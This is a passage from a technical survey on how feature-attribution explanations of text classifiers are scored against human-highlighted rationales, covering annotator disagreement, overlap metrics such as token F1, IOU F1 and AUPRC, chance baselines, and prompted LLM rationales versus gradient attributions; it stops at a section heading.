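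Consistent annotators can still choose the wrong label, and the words they highlight to justify it are then misleading too. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, looked at the 597 posts in HateXplain's test set of 1,922 where their model disagreed with the official label. Two researchers with experience of hate-speech detection judged 335 of these labels, or 17% of the test set, to be problematic. Some of these posts, for example, were labelled "normal" but used derogatory language about a group. The review covered only posts where the model and the label disagreed, so it doesn't show how many of the other labels are wrong. The reviewers also had some reason to side with the model.

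### Majority, union and graded rationales

When several people highlight the same text, researchers have to combine their marks before comparing them with an attribution. *Disagreeing Rationales* shows a HateXplain post attacking supporters of immigration and refugees, with the words each of three annotators marked. A majority rationale keeps the words at least two of them marked, and a union rationale keeps any word that anyone marked. A graded rationale, usually called a soft rationale, scores each word by the fraction of annotators who marked it.

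| Words in the post | Annotators who marked them | Majority | Union | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| illegal, liberal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| All other words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority rationale omits "idiot", the one plain insult in the post. The annotator who highlighted it was also the only one who labelled the post offensive; the other two called it hate speech. She may have highlighted different words because she was justifying a different label, in which case the majority vote removed a good reason for that label. This is uncertain because Mathew and colleagues asked for words that justified the final class and couldn't always get the original labeller to do the highlighting.

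The union of the annotators' highlights includes "idiot", but it would also include a word that someone marked by mistake. Graded scores distinguish words that everyone marked from words that one person marked. With three annotators, though, a score can take only four values, and 1/3 could reflect either a minority view or a mistake.

Mathew and colleagues used graded rationales to train classifiers, which required scores that add up to 1 across each post. They averaged the annotators' marks and then applied a softmax, a function that exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the results. A plain softmax flattens the differences, because a word that everyone marked gets only *e*, or about 2.7, times the weight of a word that nobody marked. They therefore added a setting that sharpens the contrast and tuned it on held-out data. The fine gradations in the resulting scores come partly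 from this setting, not only from the annotators' judgements. In a normal post, every word gets the same weight.

*Disagreeing Rationales* also trains models on majority, union and graded versions of the rationales, and the scores depend on both the version used for training and the kind of metric.

### Who does the highlighting

Jakobsen and colleagues collected highlights from six groups, formed by crossing two age bands with three ethnic categories (Black, Latino and White). Their analysis covers 744 people, who each annotated about ten texts, and every text has one annotator from each group. The comparison uses only the 522 of 1,243 texts where all six annotators chose the same label, because people who disagree about a label tend to highlight different words.

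The highlights still differed. On average, white annotators' highlights matched other people's more closely than young Black annotators' did, especially on the sentiment tasks. Agreement was lowest on the common-sense questions. For example, when asked where you would find people standing in a line outside, someone who answers "bus depot" might highlight "people standing", "a line outside" or the whole phrase.

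These are differences between averages, and because only one person per group annotated each text, it is difficult to separate a group's habits from an individual's. Many people recruited as Latino described themselves as White in the survey, and the researchers replaced anyone whose answers didn't match. The groups in the analysis are therefore more distinct than the populations they represent.

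The choice of annotators still affects a model's score. Across 16 models, the overlap score averaged 0.29, and the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched annotator groups averaged 0.054, nearly a fifth of that score.

Eye tracking removes the need to instruct annotators on what to highlight. A camera records which words people look at and for how long, so nobody has to decide what counts as a reason. But readers also linger on long, rare or confusing words, so looking time reflects reading effort as well as evidence. Jakobsen and colleagues annotated film-review sentences from ZuCo, a dataset that already contains eye-tracking records, so highlights and gaze can be compared directly. A hate-speech dataset called Gaze4Hate also includes gaze. Gaze has so far been of little use as a training signal. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* cites Kozlova and colleagues (2024), who used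 it to guide models that work out what a pronoun refers to and mostly found no improvement. The evidence so far does not justify treating gaze as a substitute for highlights.

### Whether a model can use the same words

A person can usually tell the label from a good rationale alone, but a classifier may not be able to, because it has learned its own way of using the text. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) pointed out that researchers contradict themselves when they treat human rationales as the gold standard for explanations and also demand good sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because human rationales do not necessarily score well on those two measures. An explanation could therefore score lower on faithfulness as it becomes more like a person's. Both measures depend on the model as well as the words, so the same highlights can be sufficient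 for one model but not for another.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* supports this with four small language models, each fine-tuned on six datasets. The researchers measured the sufficiency of the human highlights using the probability each model gave the correct label. With the highlights alone, BERT's probability fell on average across the tasks, which suggests that it was using the rest of the text. The probability tended to rise for ModernBERT, a newer model of similar size. In one film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" produced a higher probability of "positive" than the complete sentence did.

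Predictions were generally more accurate on the 10% of examples where the probability fell most than on the 10% where it fell least. The researchers had expected higher accuracy on examples with sufficient highlights, where the probability barely fell. They conclude that sufficiency is a poor measure of how informative the highlights are in themselves, and they rename it "contextual impact".

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. If a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 on the full text, that probability can't fall by more than 0.2, so a very large fall can occur only where the model was already confident in the right answer. The pattern still supports the claim that a poor sufficiency score doesn't prove a rationale is poor, but it doesn't show that insufficient highlights help a model.

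The same caution applies to their comparison of union rationales (words that any annotator marked) and intersection rationales (words that every annotator marked) in HateXplain. All four models did better on sufficiency with the union. The researchers take this as evidence that disputed words carry useful information. That is plausible, but the union also keeps more of the post, and keeping more text usually changes a prediction less. Adding random words to the intersection until it is as long as the union would distinguish between the two explanations.

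They also trained the models to direct their attention to the highlighted words. BERT's F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, rose by 14% when it had to recognise arguments on topics it had not seen in training, and by 1% on familiar topics. GPT-Neo showed no consistent gains on any task. Models can learn something from human highlights, but how much depends on the model and the task, and a good sufficiency score didn't reliably predict it.

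### Highlights written by language models

Human highlights are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers now use language models to generate highlights instead. Mihaila wanted to train a small network to turn BERT's attention into human-like highlights, and needed rationales for two datasets that had none at word level, SST-2 (the two-class version of SST) and CoLA (a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences). Mihaila generated them with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after first comparing several models' highlights with the human ones in HateXplain, then preparing 30 hand-labelled examples for each new dataset and trying seven prompts. The final set included only rationales for which Claude had also predicted the official label.

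With the selected prompt, Claude found 77% of the important words in the SST-2 validation examples, but 42% of the words it marked were not on the reference list. On CoLA, it found 92%, and only 15% of the words it marked were not on the list. The difference makes sense because a grammatical error is usually easier to pinpoint than the evidence for a film critic's opinion. Both results probably overstate Claude's accuracy a little, because the same examples were used to choose the prompt.

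Mihaila's account of the test data is inconsistent. The main text describes two people annotating the test sets independently, but the appendix describes two people verifying some of Claude's rationales (195 for SST-2 and 51 for CoLA), with alphas of 0.84 and 0.64. Two people who start from the same machine highlights and change very little will agree almost perfectly, even if they would have highlighted different words in unmarked text. If the appendix is right, the 0.84 mainly shows that both people found Claude's choices acceptable, and it isn't comparable to the 0.49 for HateXplain, where people did the highlighting themselves.

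Pramanik and colleagues took their reference words entirely from GPT-4o and GPT-5, keeping only the words that both models marked in 2,000 passages. The caption to the results nevertheless calls them "human-annotated tokens". The two models agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.89. This is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated models would be, because both come from OpenAI and may share tendencies and mistakes. It suggests that the labels are reliable but leaves open whether they are valid. Model labels are easier to defend for this task, because the models had to find the words that answer a science question, and most readers would probably choose the same ones. That reason for trusting a model's choice does not apply to hate speech, where people themselves disagree.

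A machine-written rationale can be used in place of a human one to predict what people would highlight, if it has been checked against the highlights of unaided people on the same task. Otherwise, it shows only what a language model picks out as evidence when asked. An attribution that matches an unchecked rationale agrees with another model's output. This is weaker than agreement with people, and it is no evidence of what the classifier relied on. Using one rationale per text also hides the disagreement that graded scores preserve. Running the model several times would produce some variation, but there is no reason to expect it to resemble the variation between young and old annotators. HateXplain allows a fairer test because it has several annotators for each post. A model's highlights should match each annotator's about as well as the annotators' highlights match one another.

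## Measuring the overlap between saliency and human highlights

Resck and colleagues describe measured plausibility broadly as any function that turns an attribution's scores and a human rationale's ones and zeros into a single number. Researchers use several such functions, and which of two attributions scores as closer to the human highlights can depend on the function used.

Two invented methods show why. In the review "A slow start, but the acting is truly superb", the annotator highlighted "acting", "truly" and "superb". Method A's top five words are, in order, "superb", "slow", "acting", "but" and "truly". Method B's are "superb", "truly", "but", "slow" and "start", and it ranks "acting" last of the ten tokens. A has all three highlighted words in its top five, but it ranks the unhighlighted word "slow" second. B ranks two highlighted words first, but the third is not in its top five.

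### Precision, recall and F1

The simplest metrics compare two sets of words. Let *S* be the *k* words with the highest scores and *H* the words the annotator highlighted. Precision is the share of selected words that the annotator highlighted, recall is the share of highlighted words that the method selected, and F1 combines the two:

precision = |*S* ∩ *H*| / |*S*|

recall = |*S* ∩ *H*| / |*H*|

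F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|*S* ∩ *H*| / (|*S*| + |*H*|)

At *k* = 2, method A selects "superb" and "slow". Its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1/3 and its F1 is 0.40. Method B selects "superb" and "truly", for a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.80. The table gives token F1 at other cut-offs, along with the average score of a random selection and the best possible score for a selection of that size.

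| Words selected (*k*) | A | B | Random selection | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

B does better at *k* = 2, A does better at *k* = 5, and they tie everywhere else in the table. Researchers who used only *k* = 2 would therefore reach the opposite conclusion about these two attributions from those who used only *k* = 5.

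The highest possible F1 also depends on *k*. A method that selects five words when the annotator highlighted three must include at least two wrong ones, so A's 0.75 at *k* = 5 is the maximum. B's 0.80 at *k* = 2 is also the maximum, because two words can't cover all three. An F1 of 0.75 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing both *k* and the length of the human rationale. Highlighting the entire review scores 0.46, which is higher than the score for A's top two words.

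### Intersection over union and matching spans

Intersection over union (IOU) divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either:

IOU = |*S* ∩ *H*| / |*S* ∪ *H*|

At *k* = 3, A and B each share two words with the annotator. Each method and the annotator together select four distinct words, so both methods have an IOU of 2/4 = 0.50. For a single text, IOU gives no information beyond token F1, because F1 = 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), so the two metrics always rank methods in the same order.

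DeYoung and colleagues use IOU differently, to decide whether two spans of text match. They considered exact matching too harsh because people tend to highlight phrases, and one extra word at the end of a phrase rarely changes its meaning. Their IOU F1 treats each run of neighbouring words as a span. A selected span counts as a match if its IOU with some highlighted span passes a threshold. The metric then computes F1 from matched spans instead of matched words.

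The annotator's spans are "acting" and "truly superb". At *k* = 3, A selects three one-word spans: "slow", "acting" and "superb". "Acting" matches exactly, and "superb" covers one of the two words in "truly superb", for an IOU of exactly 0.5. B selects "but" and "truly superb", and only "truly superb" matches.

Whether A or B scores higher depends on whether a match requires an IOU of at least 0.5 or more than 0.5. With "at least", A matches two of its three spans and finds both of the annotator's, so its F1 is 0.80 and B's is 0.50. With "more than", "superb" no longer counts as a match, and A's F1 drops to 0.40 while B's stays at 0.50.

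The ERASER paper requires an overlap of more than 0.5, so B wins under its written rule. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software framework for comparing attribution methods, also describes a match as an overlap above 50%. But *run eval iou*, an evaluation script in RPI's code repository, counts an overlap equal to its threshold as a match. Borderline cases are common when highlights are short, since one word out of two gives exactly 0.5. Anyone reproducing a published score therefore has to check the comparison in the code as well as the definition in the paper.

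Two papers that report "IOU F1" may not have computed the same thing. ferret, a Python package for evaluating attributions, computes plain IOU over the whole text, with no spans and no threshold. *EvalxNLP* describes a threshold, but its software may not apply one, because its published IOU F1 scores rank eight methods in exactly the same order as token F1 and are about as large as plain IOU would be. *Disagreeing Rationales* mentions a threshold in its main text, but its appendix defines IOU F1 as 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU), which equals token F1. Its results can't come from that formula, because one model scores 0.141 on IOU F1 and 0.504 on token F1.

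Matching by span can also reverse the ranking of real systems. DeYoung and colleagues used film reviews to test two versions of Lei and colleagues' generator-encoder model. The version trained without human rationales did better on token F1 (0.322 against 0.285) but far worse on IOU F1 (0.012 against 0.124), probably because it picked words from the right passages without reproducing the phrases. Three separate words inside an eight-word highlight have perfect token precision, but each has an IOU of 1/8 with the highlight, so none counts as a match. Attribution methods score words one at a time, so they are at a disadvantage on this metric whenever annotators mark long phrases or whole sentences.

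### Average precision and the area under the curve

A metric that uses the full ranking avoids the choice of *k*. Average precision goes down the ranking, notes the precision each time it reaches a highlighted word, and averages those values. A reaches the highlighted words at ranks 1, 3 and 5, and B at ranks 1, 2 and 10:

A: (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3 = 0.756

B: (1 + 1 + 3/10) / 3 = 0.767

B scores slightly higher, although it ranks "acting" below the comma. Average precision gives so much weight to the top of the ranking that two correct words there outweigh a complete miss further down. That may suit a display that shows only a few words, but it is a choice about what matters. The mean of average precision over many texts is called mean average precision (MAP).

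The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is closely related to average precision. Each cut-off gives a precision and a recall, which are plotted as a point, and AUPRC is the area under the line through those points. Average precision computes that area in steps, while ferret joins the points with straight lines, which gives 0.711 for A and 0.754 for B. The order is the same as with average precision, but the gap is about four times as large.

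Straight lines cause a bigger problem when many words have the same score. If an attribution gives every word the same score, it contains no information, and the only cut-off selects every word. Recall is then 1, and precision is the share of highlighted words, *p*. The software adds a conventional starting point at recall 0 and precision 1. The area under the line joining these two points is (1 + *p*)/2, or 0.65 for the example review, not far below A's 0.711. The attribution's average precision is 0.30.

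Tied scores may have affected published results. For the long medical articles in their benchmark, DeYoung and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.506 for attention and 0.014 for random scores. Yet removing the words that attention ranked highest barely changed the model's predictions, much like removing random words. If *p* is about 0.014, identical scores would give an area of 0.507. In a text of nearly 5,000 tokens, most attention weights are tiny, and rounding could easily make many of them equal. The published figures don't prove that this happened, but the possibility makes 0.506 weak evidence that attention found the right sentences.

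### The chance level

Random saliency scores achieve a higher token F1 when people highlight more of the text. If the annotator highlights *h* of *n* words and a method picks *k* words at random, the expected token F1 is 2*kh* / (*n*(*k* + *h*)), which rises with both *h* and *k*. The random column in the table above uses this formula.

For average precision and AUPRC, the chance level in a long text is close to the share of highlighted words. It is higher in a short text, where a highlighted word ranked near the top by chance raises the score more. If three of ten words are highlighted, a random ranking has an expected average precision of 0.45. If 30 of 100 words are highlighted, the share is still 0.3, but the expected value is 0.33.

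The AUPRC results from DeYoung and colleagues show how much this matters when comparing datasets.

| Dataset | Average tokens | Random scores | Simple gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 774 | 0.259 | 0.385 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 327 | 0.244 | 0.232 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 303 | 0.186 | 0.224 |
| Common-sense questions (CoS-E) | 28 | 0.594 | 0.585 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 16 | 0.357 | 0.416 |

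Gradients have their highest score, 0.585, on the common-sense questions, where they do slightly worse than random scores. Their much lower score on film reviews, 0.385, is the best result in the table relative to chance.

### Signs, punctuation and word pieces

Words that count against the predicted class get negative scores, and ferret has an option that sets these scores to zero before it computes plausibility. This creates ties, which can raise the area under the curve when its points are joined by straight lines. Suppose the last five words in B's ranking, including "acting", have negative scores. Setting those scores to zero raises B's area from 0.754 to 0.783, even though the method still treats "acting" as evidence against the label. If A's last five words have negative scores, setting them to zero doesn't change A's area, because none of those words is highlighted.

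Annotators rarely highlight punctuation, so any importance that a method assigns to it lowers the score. A method that ranked the comma first, followed by the three highlighted words, would have an average precision of 0.64. Leaving out punctuation would raise that to 1.00. The same applies to the special tokens that models such as BERT add at the start and end of a text, which ferret can drop. Leaving such tokens out is reasonable for a comparison with people, but if the classifier relied on the comma, the omission would hide this and the perfect score would be misleading.

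Splitting words into tokens can break a tie between two methods. With whole words, A and B both had an F1 of 0.67. Suppose the model splits "superb" into two tokens and the evaluation copies the annotator's highlight to both, so that four tokens are highlighted in total. If both pieces stay at the top of each ranking, A's top three tokens are the two pieces and "slow", for an F1 of 0.57, while B's are the two pieces and "truly", for an F1 of 0.86.

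### Averaging over documents

A benchmark has to combine the scores of many texts. A macro average computes F1 for each text and takes the mean, while a micro average adds up the word counts from all texts and computes F1 once. Suppose a method and an annotator each select three words in a short review and agree on two, then each select 60 words in a long review and agree on 12. The macro average is 0.43, but the micro average is 0.22 because most of the selected words come from the long review. ferret offers both and uses the macro average by default.

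Recall is undefined for texts without highlights because it would require dividing by zero, so these texts need a separate rule. Resck and colleagues left neutral tweets out of their main version of a sentiment dataset because that class had no rationales. ferret returns an IOU of 0 when neither the person nor the method selected anything, so an explanation that correctly selects nothing gets the worst possible score.

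### Fixed and adaptive cut-offs

Most studies keep the same number of words, *k*, for every text. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, list earlier choices of 1, 2, 6 and 11 words, and one study that kept every word with a score above 0.1. Such a threshold selects less from longer sentences, because individual scores tend to shrink as the number of words grows. A fixed *k* can drop a word that scores almost the same as the last word kept, or include words that hardly matter. To convert scores into rationales, DeYoung and colleagues set *k* to the average length of the human rationales in each dataset. This is sensible on average, but rationale lengths can vary a lot within a dataset. In e-SNLI, annotators highlighted an average of 4 words, with a standard deviation of 3. With *k* = 4, a method can score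 at most 0.40 on a sentence pair where the annotator highlighted only one word.

Setting *k* for each text to the number of words its annotator highlighted removes this ceiling and makes precision, recall and F1 equal. However, the evaluation then uses information from the human highlights, which wouldn't be available when the method explains a new text.

Kamp and colleagues choose *k* from the attribution scores, without any human data. Their rule keeps a word if it scores higher than both its neighbours and the sentence average. The number of words kept can therefore differ between sentences and between methods.

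Suppose B's scores for the ten tokens, in sentence order, are 0.03, 0.11, 0.08, 0.04, 0.14, 0.05, 0.01, 0.02, 0.22 and 0.30. Their average is 0.10. If the last word only needs a higher score than the one before it, the rule keeps "slow", "but" and "superb". It drops "truly", which has the second-highest score, because "superb" next to it scores higher. B's F1 falls to 0.33, half its value with a fixed *k* of 3. Kamp and colleagues want one peak to stand for a whole phrase, and they acknowledge that this may not suit people's habit of highlighting words in chunks.

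They tested the rule on e-SNLI with a small classifier, DistilBERT, and six ways of computing scores. To compare methods, they devised a metric called agreement@*k*. It takes every word that at least one method selected, finds the share of methods that selected it, and averages those shares. At *k* = 3, A and B both select "superb", and each selects two words that the other doesn't, so their agreement is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.60. With two methods, the metric can't fall below 0.5, even if they select no words in common, and it is always 1 when *k* equals the sentence's length.

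With a fixed *k*, methods that delete or mask words agreed better with human highlights at small cut-offs, while gradient-based methods needed a larger *k* to do comparably well. The adaptive rule brought integrated gradients and gradient times input closer to the other methods. However, it selected 7.3 words on average for integrated gradients, and agreement tends to rise with *k*, so the rule should be compared with a fixed *k* of about 7. Kamp and colleagues found no improvement over any fixed *k* above 5. The rule's main advantage is that it picked a reasonable number of words without using human rationales.

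*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) builds on this rule and points out that earlier adaptive cut-offs don't explicitly handle negative scores. If a sentence contains strong evidence against the label, the average score can be below zero, and a word with a slightly negative score could then be counted as important.

### Scores for graded rationales

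Token F1 needs a yes or no for each word, so it can't use a graded rationale directly. One simple extension counts a word marked by two of three annotators as two-thirds of a hit. If *g* is a word's grade, then

graded F1 = 2 × (sum of *g* over the selected words) / (*k* + sum of *g* over all words).

This gives the same result as adding up the hits and highlights of all the annotators before computing F1.

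Two explanations of the HateXplain post about supporters of immigration could both select the four words that all three annotators marked, but differ in the fifth word they select. One could add "illegal", which two annotators marked, and the other "idiot", which only one marked.

| Fifth word | Majority rationale | Union rationale | Graded rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| illegal | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
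| idiot | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

Highlighting "idiot" counts as a mistake under the majority rationale, while "idiot" and "illegal" count equally under the union rationale. The graded score is slightly higher for "illegal" because one more annotator highlighted it. However, no explanation can reach a graded score of 1 unless the annotators agree completely, and the maximum for this post is 0.86.

Kamp and colleagues instead turn the grades into a human ranking and break ties at random. The human top five for this post would be the four unanimous words plus either "illegal" or "liberal", which were each marked by two annotators. An explanation that selects the four unanimous words and "illegal" would match either all five of the human top five or four of them, depending on how the tie is broken.

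DeYoung and colleagues compute AUPRC from graded attribution scores and a binary human rationale, so the common description of it as a "soft" metric can mislead. *Disagreeing Rationales* also applies AUPRC to graded human rationales, but gives no formula for how a word with a grade of 1/3 enters precision and recall. The choice of metric greatly affected its HateXplain results. A model trained on majority rationales scored 0.141 on IOU F1 and 0.745 on AUPRC, while the same kind of model trained on union rationales scored 0.495 on IOU F1 and 0.239 on AUPRC.

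### What a reported score needs

A random baseline has to use the same texts, tokens and cut-off as the scores it accompanies. Dhaini and colleagues compared eight methods on film reviews without reporting a random baseline. SHAP, which estimates each word's contribution by removing words in different combinations, had the best AUPRC, at 0.290. The other seven ranged from 0.245 to 0.256. Random scores got 0.259 on the film reviews in DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, so those seven methods may be no better than chance. But they may also be well above it, because Dhaini and colleagues used the full dataset and a different model, which could change the share of highlighted tokens.

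A human baseline shows how well a person would do on the same test. A second annotator who highlights only "truly" and "superb" in the example review gets an F1 of 0.80 against the first annotator's highlights, the same score B gets at *k* = 2.

The human baseline has to compare each annotator's highlights with someone else's. For film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues report a human F1 of 0.80, with a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.99, but as with e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with a majority that included her own highlights. With only two annotators, the majority presumably means the words that both highlighted, so high recall is almost guaranteed. If the two highlighted similar amounts of text, comparing them directly would give an F1 of about 0.69, a fairer target for an attribution.

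Readers also need enough detail about the cut-off rule to repeat it, including how the researchers chose *k*, whether they computed it per text or per dataset, and how they handled negative scores, punctuation and word pieces. For IOU F1, readers also need the threshold and whether an overlap equal to it counts as a match. If the conclusion depends on *k*, plotting F1 against *k* is less misleading than reporting a single value.

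Finally, the scores need confidence intervals. Apart from SHAP, the methods that Dhaini and colleagues compared differ by less than 0.005 in token F1, and their results don't show whether the ranking would hold on a new set of reviews. The interval should be for the difference between two methods on the same texts, since a review that is hard for one is often hard for the other. A researcher can draw a new sample of reviews from the test set with replacement, recompute the difference, and repeat this a thousand times. If the middle 95% of the results includes zero, the test hasn't established which method agrees more with the human highlights. This interval accounts for the choice of texts but not for differences between training runs. Kamp and colleagues trained their classifier ten times with different random seeds and analysed the one whose attributions differed least from the others.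 This guards against choosing an atypical model but doesn't show how much the scores would change with another of the ten.

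## How closely different attribution methods match people

Low overlap between an attribution and a human rationale can have three causes, and the overlap score alone isn't enough to tell them apart. The model may have used different evidence than people did, the attribution method may have misidentified the evidence the model used, or the human rationale may be incomplete.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, asked language models which words in a short biography showed that its subject was a surgeon. The text mentions basic surgical training, the MRCS (a British surgical qualification) and work as an SpR (a specialist registrar, a doctor in advanced training). The human rationale is "surgical", "training" and "MRCS". GPT-4 Turbo gave "SpR" instead of "training", and Mistral-7B gave "His" instead. Both models' lists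 share two of their three words with the human rationale, so each has an F1 of 0.67.

"SpR" is reasonable evidence, but the annotators didn't mark it, so the human rationale is probably incomplete. "His" is harder to judge. Mistral may have leaned towards "surgeon" because the subject is a man, which would make its list evidence of bias, or the word may have had no effect on its answer, which would make the list inaccurate. The models produced these lists themselves, but an attribution method that scored "His" highly would raise the same question.

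Researchers can narrow down the cause of a mismatch with human highlights by changing one thing at a time. If two attribution methods score differently on the same model and the same highlights, the gap must come from the methods. That doesn't show which method is more accurate, because the one with the lower score may correctly reflect a model that relies on different evidence than people do. If researchers retrain the model but keep the method and the highlights, any change in the score must come from the model. Comparing highlights from several annotators shows how much mismatch to expect between people.

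### Single words, pairs and spans in small classifiers

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, scored attribution methods against human highlights by mean average precision. They measured faithfulness separately, and Fayyaz and colleagues later cited those results as one reason for using attention, simple gradients and gradient times input on language models. The model, the method and the highlights all affect average precision, so the score alone can't separate their effects.

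*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) extended the measure to explanations that link words. For the sentences "A man playing guitar on stage" and "A man playing banjo on the floor", an ordinary attribution scores "guitar" and "banjo" separately. A pair explanation gives one score to the link between them, and a span explanation scores the link between phrases, such as "on stage" and "on the floor".

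The researchers fine-tuned two small models, BERT and BART, on SNLI (the sentence pairs behind e-SNLI) and FEVER (claims with evidence). They computed all three kinds of explanation (single words, word pairs and spans) from Shapley values, attention and integrated gradients. Spans contain more words than pairs or single words, so they matched the number of words across the three kinds. The table gives BERT's mean average precision for individual words, with randomly selected words for comparison.

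| Dataset | Explanation | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Single words | 0.755 | 0.776 | 0.707 | 0.763 |
| SNLI | Word pairs | 0.749 | 0.796 | 0.732 | 0.750 |
| SNLI | Spans | 0.756 | 0.783 | 0.765 | 0.770 |
| FEVER | Single words | 0.581 | 0.569 | 0.611 | 0.631 |
| FEVER | Word pairs | 0.669 | 0.673 | 0.705 | 0.659 |
| FEVER | Spans | 0.670 | 0.687 | 0.722 | 0.675 |

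Sun and colleagues conclude that pairs and spans agree with people more than single words do, but ten of the 18 scores are below their random baseline and none is more than 0.05 above it. Attention scores higher on SNLI with spans than with single words, but it beats the matching baseline by 0.013 in both cases. BART's span explanations did better on SNLI, scoring between 0.763 and 0.828 against a baseline of 0.700.

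The random baselines are also surprisingly high. In DeYoung and colleagues' benchmark, random scores reached only 0.357 on e-SNLI with a closely related measure. Either the human rationales here cover much more of each sentence pair or the calculation differs, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.

The comparison on FEVER puts single words at a disadvantage. No annotators had marked single words in this dataset, so the researchers extracted them from annotations of word pairs. A word can belong to such a pair because of its link to a word in the other text, even if nobody would highlight it alone. This may be a case of the third cause, a human rationale that doesn't suit the explanation being evaluated.

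The evidence for spans is stronger on a test of whether an explanation links the same phrases that people linked. On SNLI, BERT's attention-based spans scored 0.574 on this test, against 0.338 for random spans. Single-word attributions can't be scored this way because they contain no links.

The three methods explain the same BERT classifier and are compared with the same human highlights, so the differences between them must come from the methods. On single words, attention matches people best on SNLI and worst on FEVER, while integrated gradients match them worst on SNLI and best on FEVER. A method's rank on one dataset is therefore a poor predictor of its rank on another.

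Sun and colleagues also found that single words had the highest comprehensiveness in 7 of 12 comparisons, although they usually matched human rationales less closely than pairs or spans did. This could mean that the classifiers used evidence people don't mark. But the researchers also suggest that spans have low comprehensiveness because they include neighbouring words that make a phrase coherent without affecting the prediction.

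### Prompted words against attributions

One can also prompt a language model for a rationale, which requires no access to its gradients. Fayyaz and colleagues compared prompted rationales with attributions on 300 test examples each from e-SNLI and FEVER, and on 100 biographies from MedicalBios, where the task is to choose among five medical occupations.

For prompting, they gave the model the text and the correct label and asked for the *k* most important words, where *k* was the number of words people had highlighted. For attribution, they appended the correct label to the classification prompt, computed how much each input token contributed to that label, and kept the top *k* words. They then fine-tuned three open models on labelled examples, without human rationales, and repeated both tests. The table shows token F1 for prompting and for gradient times input.

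| Dataset | Model | Prompting, before fine-tuning | Gradient times input, before | Prompting, after fine-tuning | Gradient times input, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Mistral-7B | 0.401 | 0.405 | 0.353 | 0.427 |
| e-SNLI | Llama-2-7B | 0.457 | 0.354 | 0.443 | 0.464 |
| e-SNLI | Llama-3-8B | 0.431 | 0.446 | 0.300 | 0.492 |
| FEVER | Mistral-7B | 0.262 | 0.364 | 0.265 | 0.392 |
| FEVER | Llama-2-7B | 0.209 | 0.310 | 0.204 | 0.381 |
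| FEVER | Llama-3-8B | 0.288 | 0.353 | 0.326 | 0.363 |
| MedicalBios | Mistral-7B | 0.441 | 0.401 | 0.450 | 0.454 |
| MedicalBios | Llama-2-7B | 0.498 | 0.378 | 0.505 | 0.354 |
| MedicalBios | Llama-3-8B | 0.600 | 0.456 | 0.598 | 0.467 |

Gradient times input matches people better than prompted words do in 12 of the 18 comparisons. Using the best of the three attribution methods instead gives the same count. The paper therefore concludes that attributions usually agree with people more than prompted words do, especially after fine-tuning.

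### Why the conclusion reversed

In the first version of the same paper, Fayyaz and colleagues concluded that prompted words matched people better. For the second version, from October 2024, they added FEVER, changed the prompts and fine-tuned the models for ten epochs (passes through the training data).

Half of attribution's 12 wins come from FEVER. Without that dataset, attribution and prompting win six comparisons each. Before fine-tuning, prompting wins four of the six comparisons on e-SNLI and MedicalBios, which is consistent with the first version. After fine-tuning, gradient times input wins four of the six. The reversal therefore depends on the new dataset and on whether the models have learned the task. These counts can't isolate the effect of the new prompts.

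The wins on FEVER are also weak evidence for attributions. Random words score 0.339 there, and the words that each of the three open models gives when prompted score lower, both before and after fine-tuning. Gradient times input scores at most about 0.05 above chance, and it scores below chance for Llama-2 before fine-tuning.

The words a model lists when prompted could score below chance for several reasons. A model tends to list keywords, while the human rationales for FEVER can include small words. In one example, people marked "Alton", "on", "October" and "15" as evidence that a debate took place in Alton, Illinois. Fayyaz and colleagues also note that models may return the wrong number of words, or words that aren't in the text, which a random selection never does.

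Some of attribution's lead over prompting after fine-tuning comes from prompting getting worse. On e-SNLI, the score for the words Llama-3 listed when prompted fell from 0.431 to 0.300, while its gradient times input score rose from 0.446 to 0.492. Training the model to answer with a single label may have made it worse at following an instruction to list words.

Prompting GPT-4 Turbo matched people best on every dataset, scoring 0.525 on e-SNLI, 0.432 on FEVER and 0.608 on MedicalBios. The researchers computed no attributions for this proprietary model, so we can't tell whether prompting beats attribution on a stronger model. Still, its scores show that the preference for attributions applies to the small open models, not to language models in general. All of the models tested are now old.

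### What fine-tuning and masking reveal about the causes

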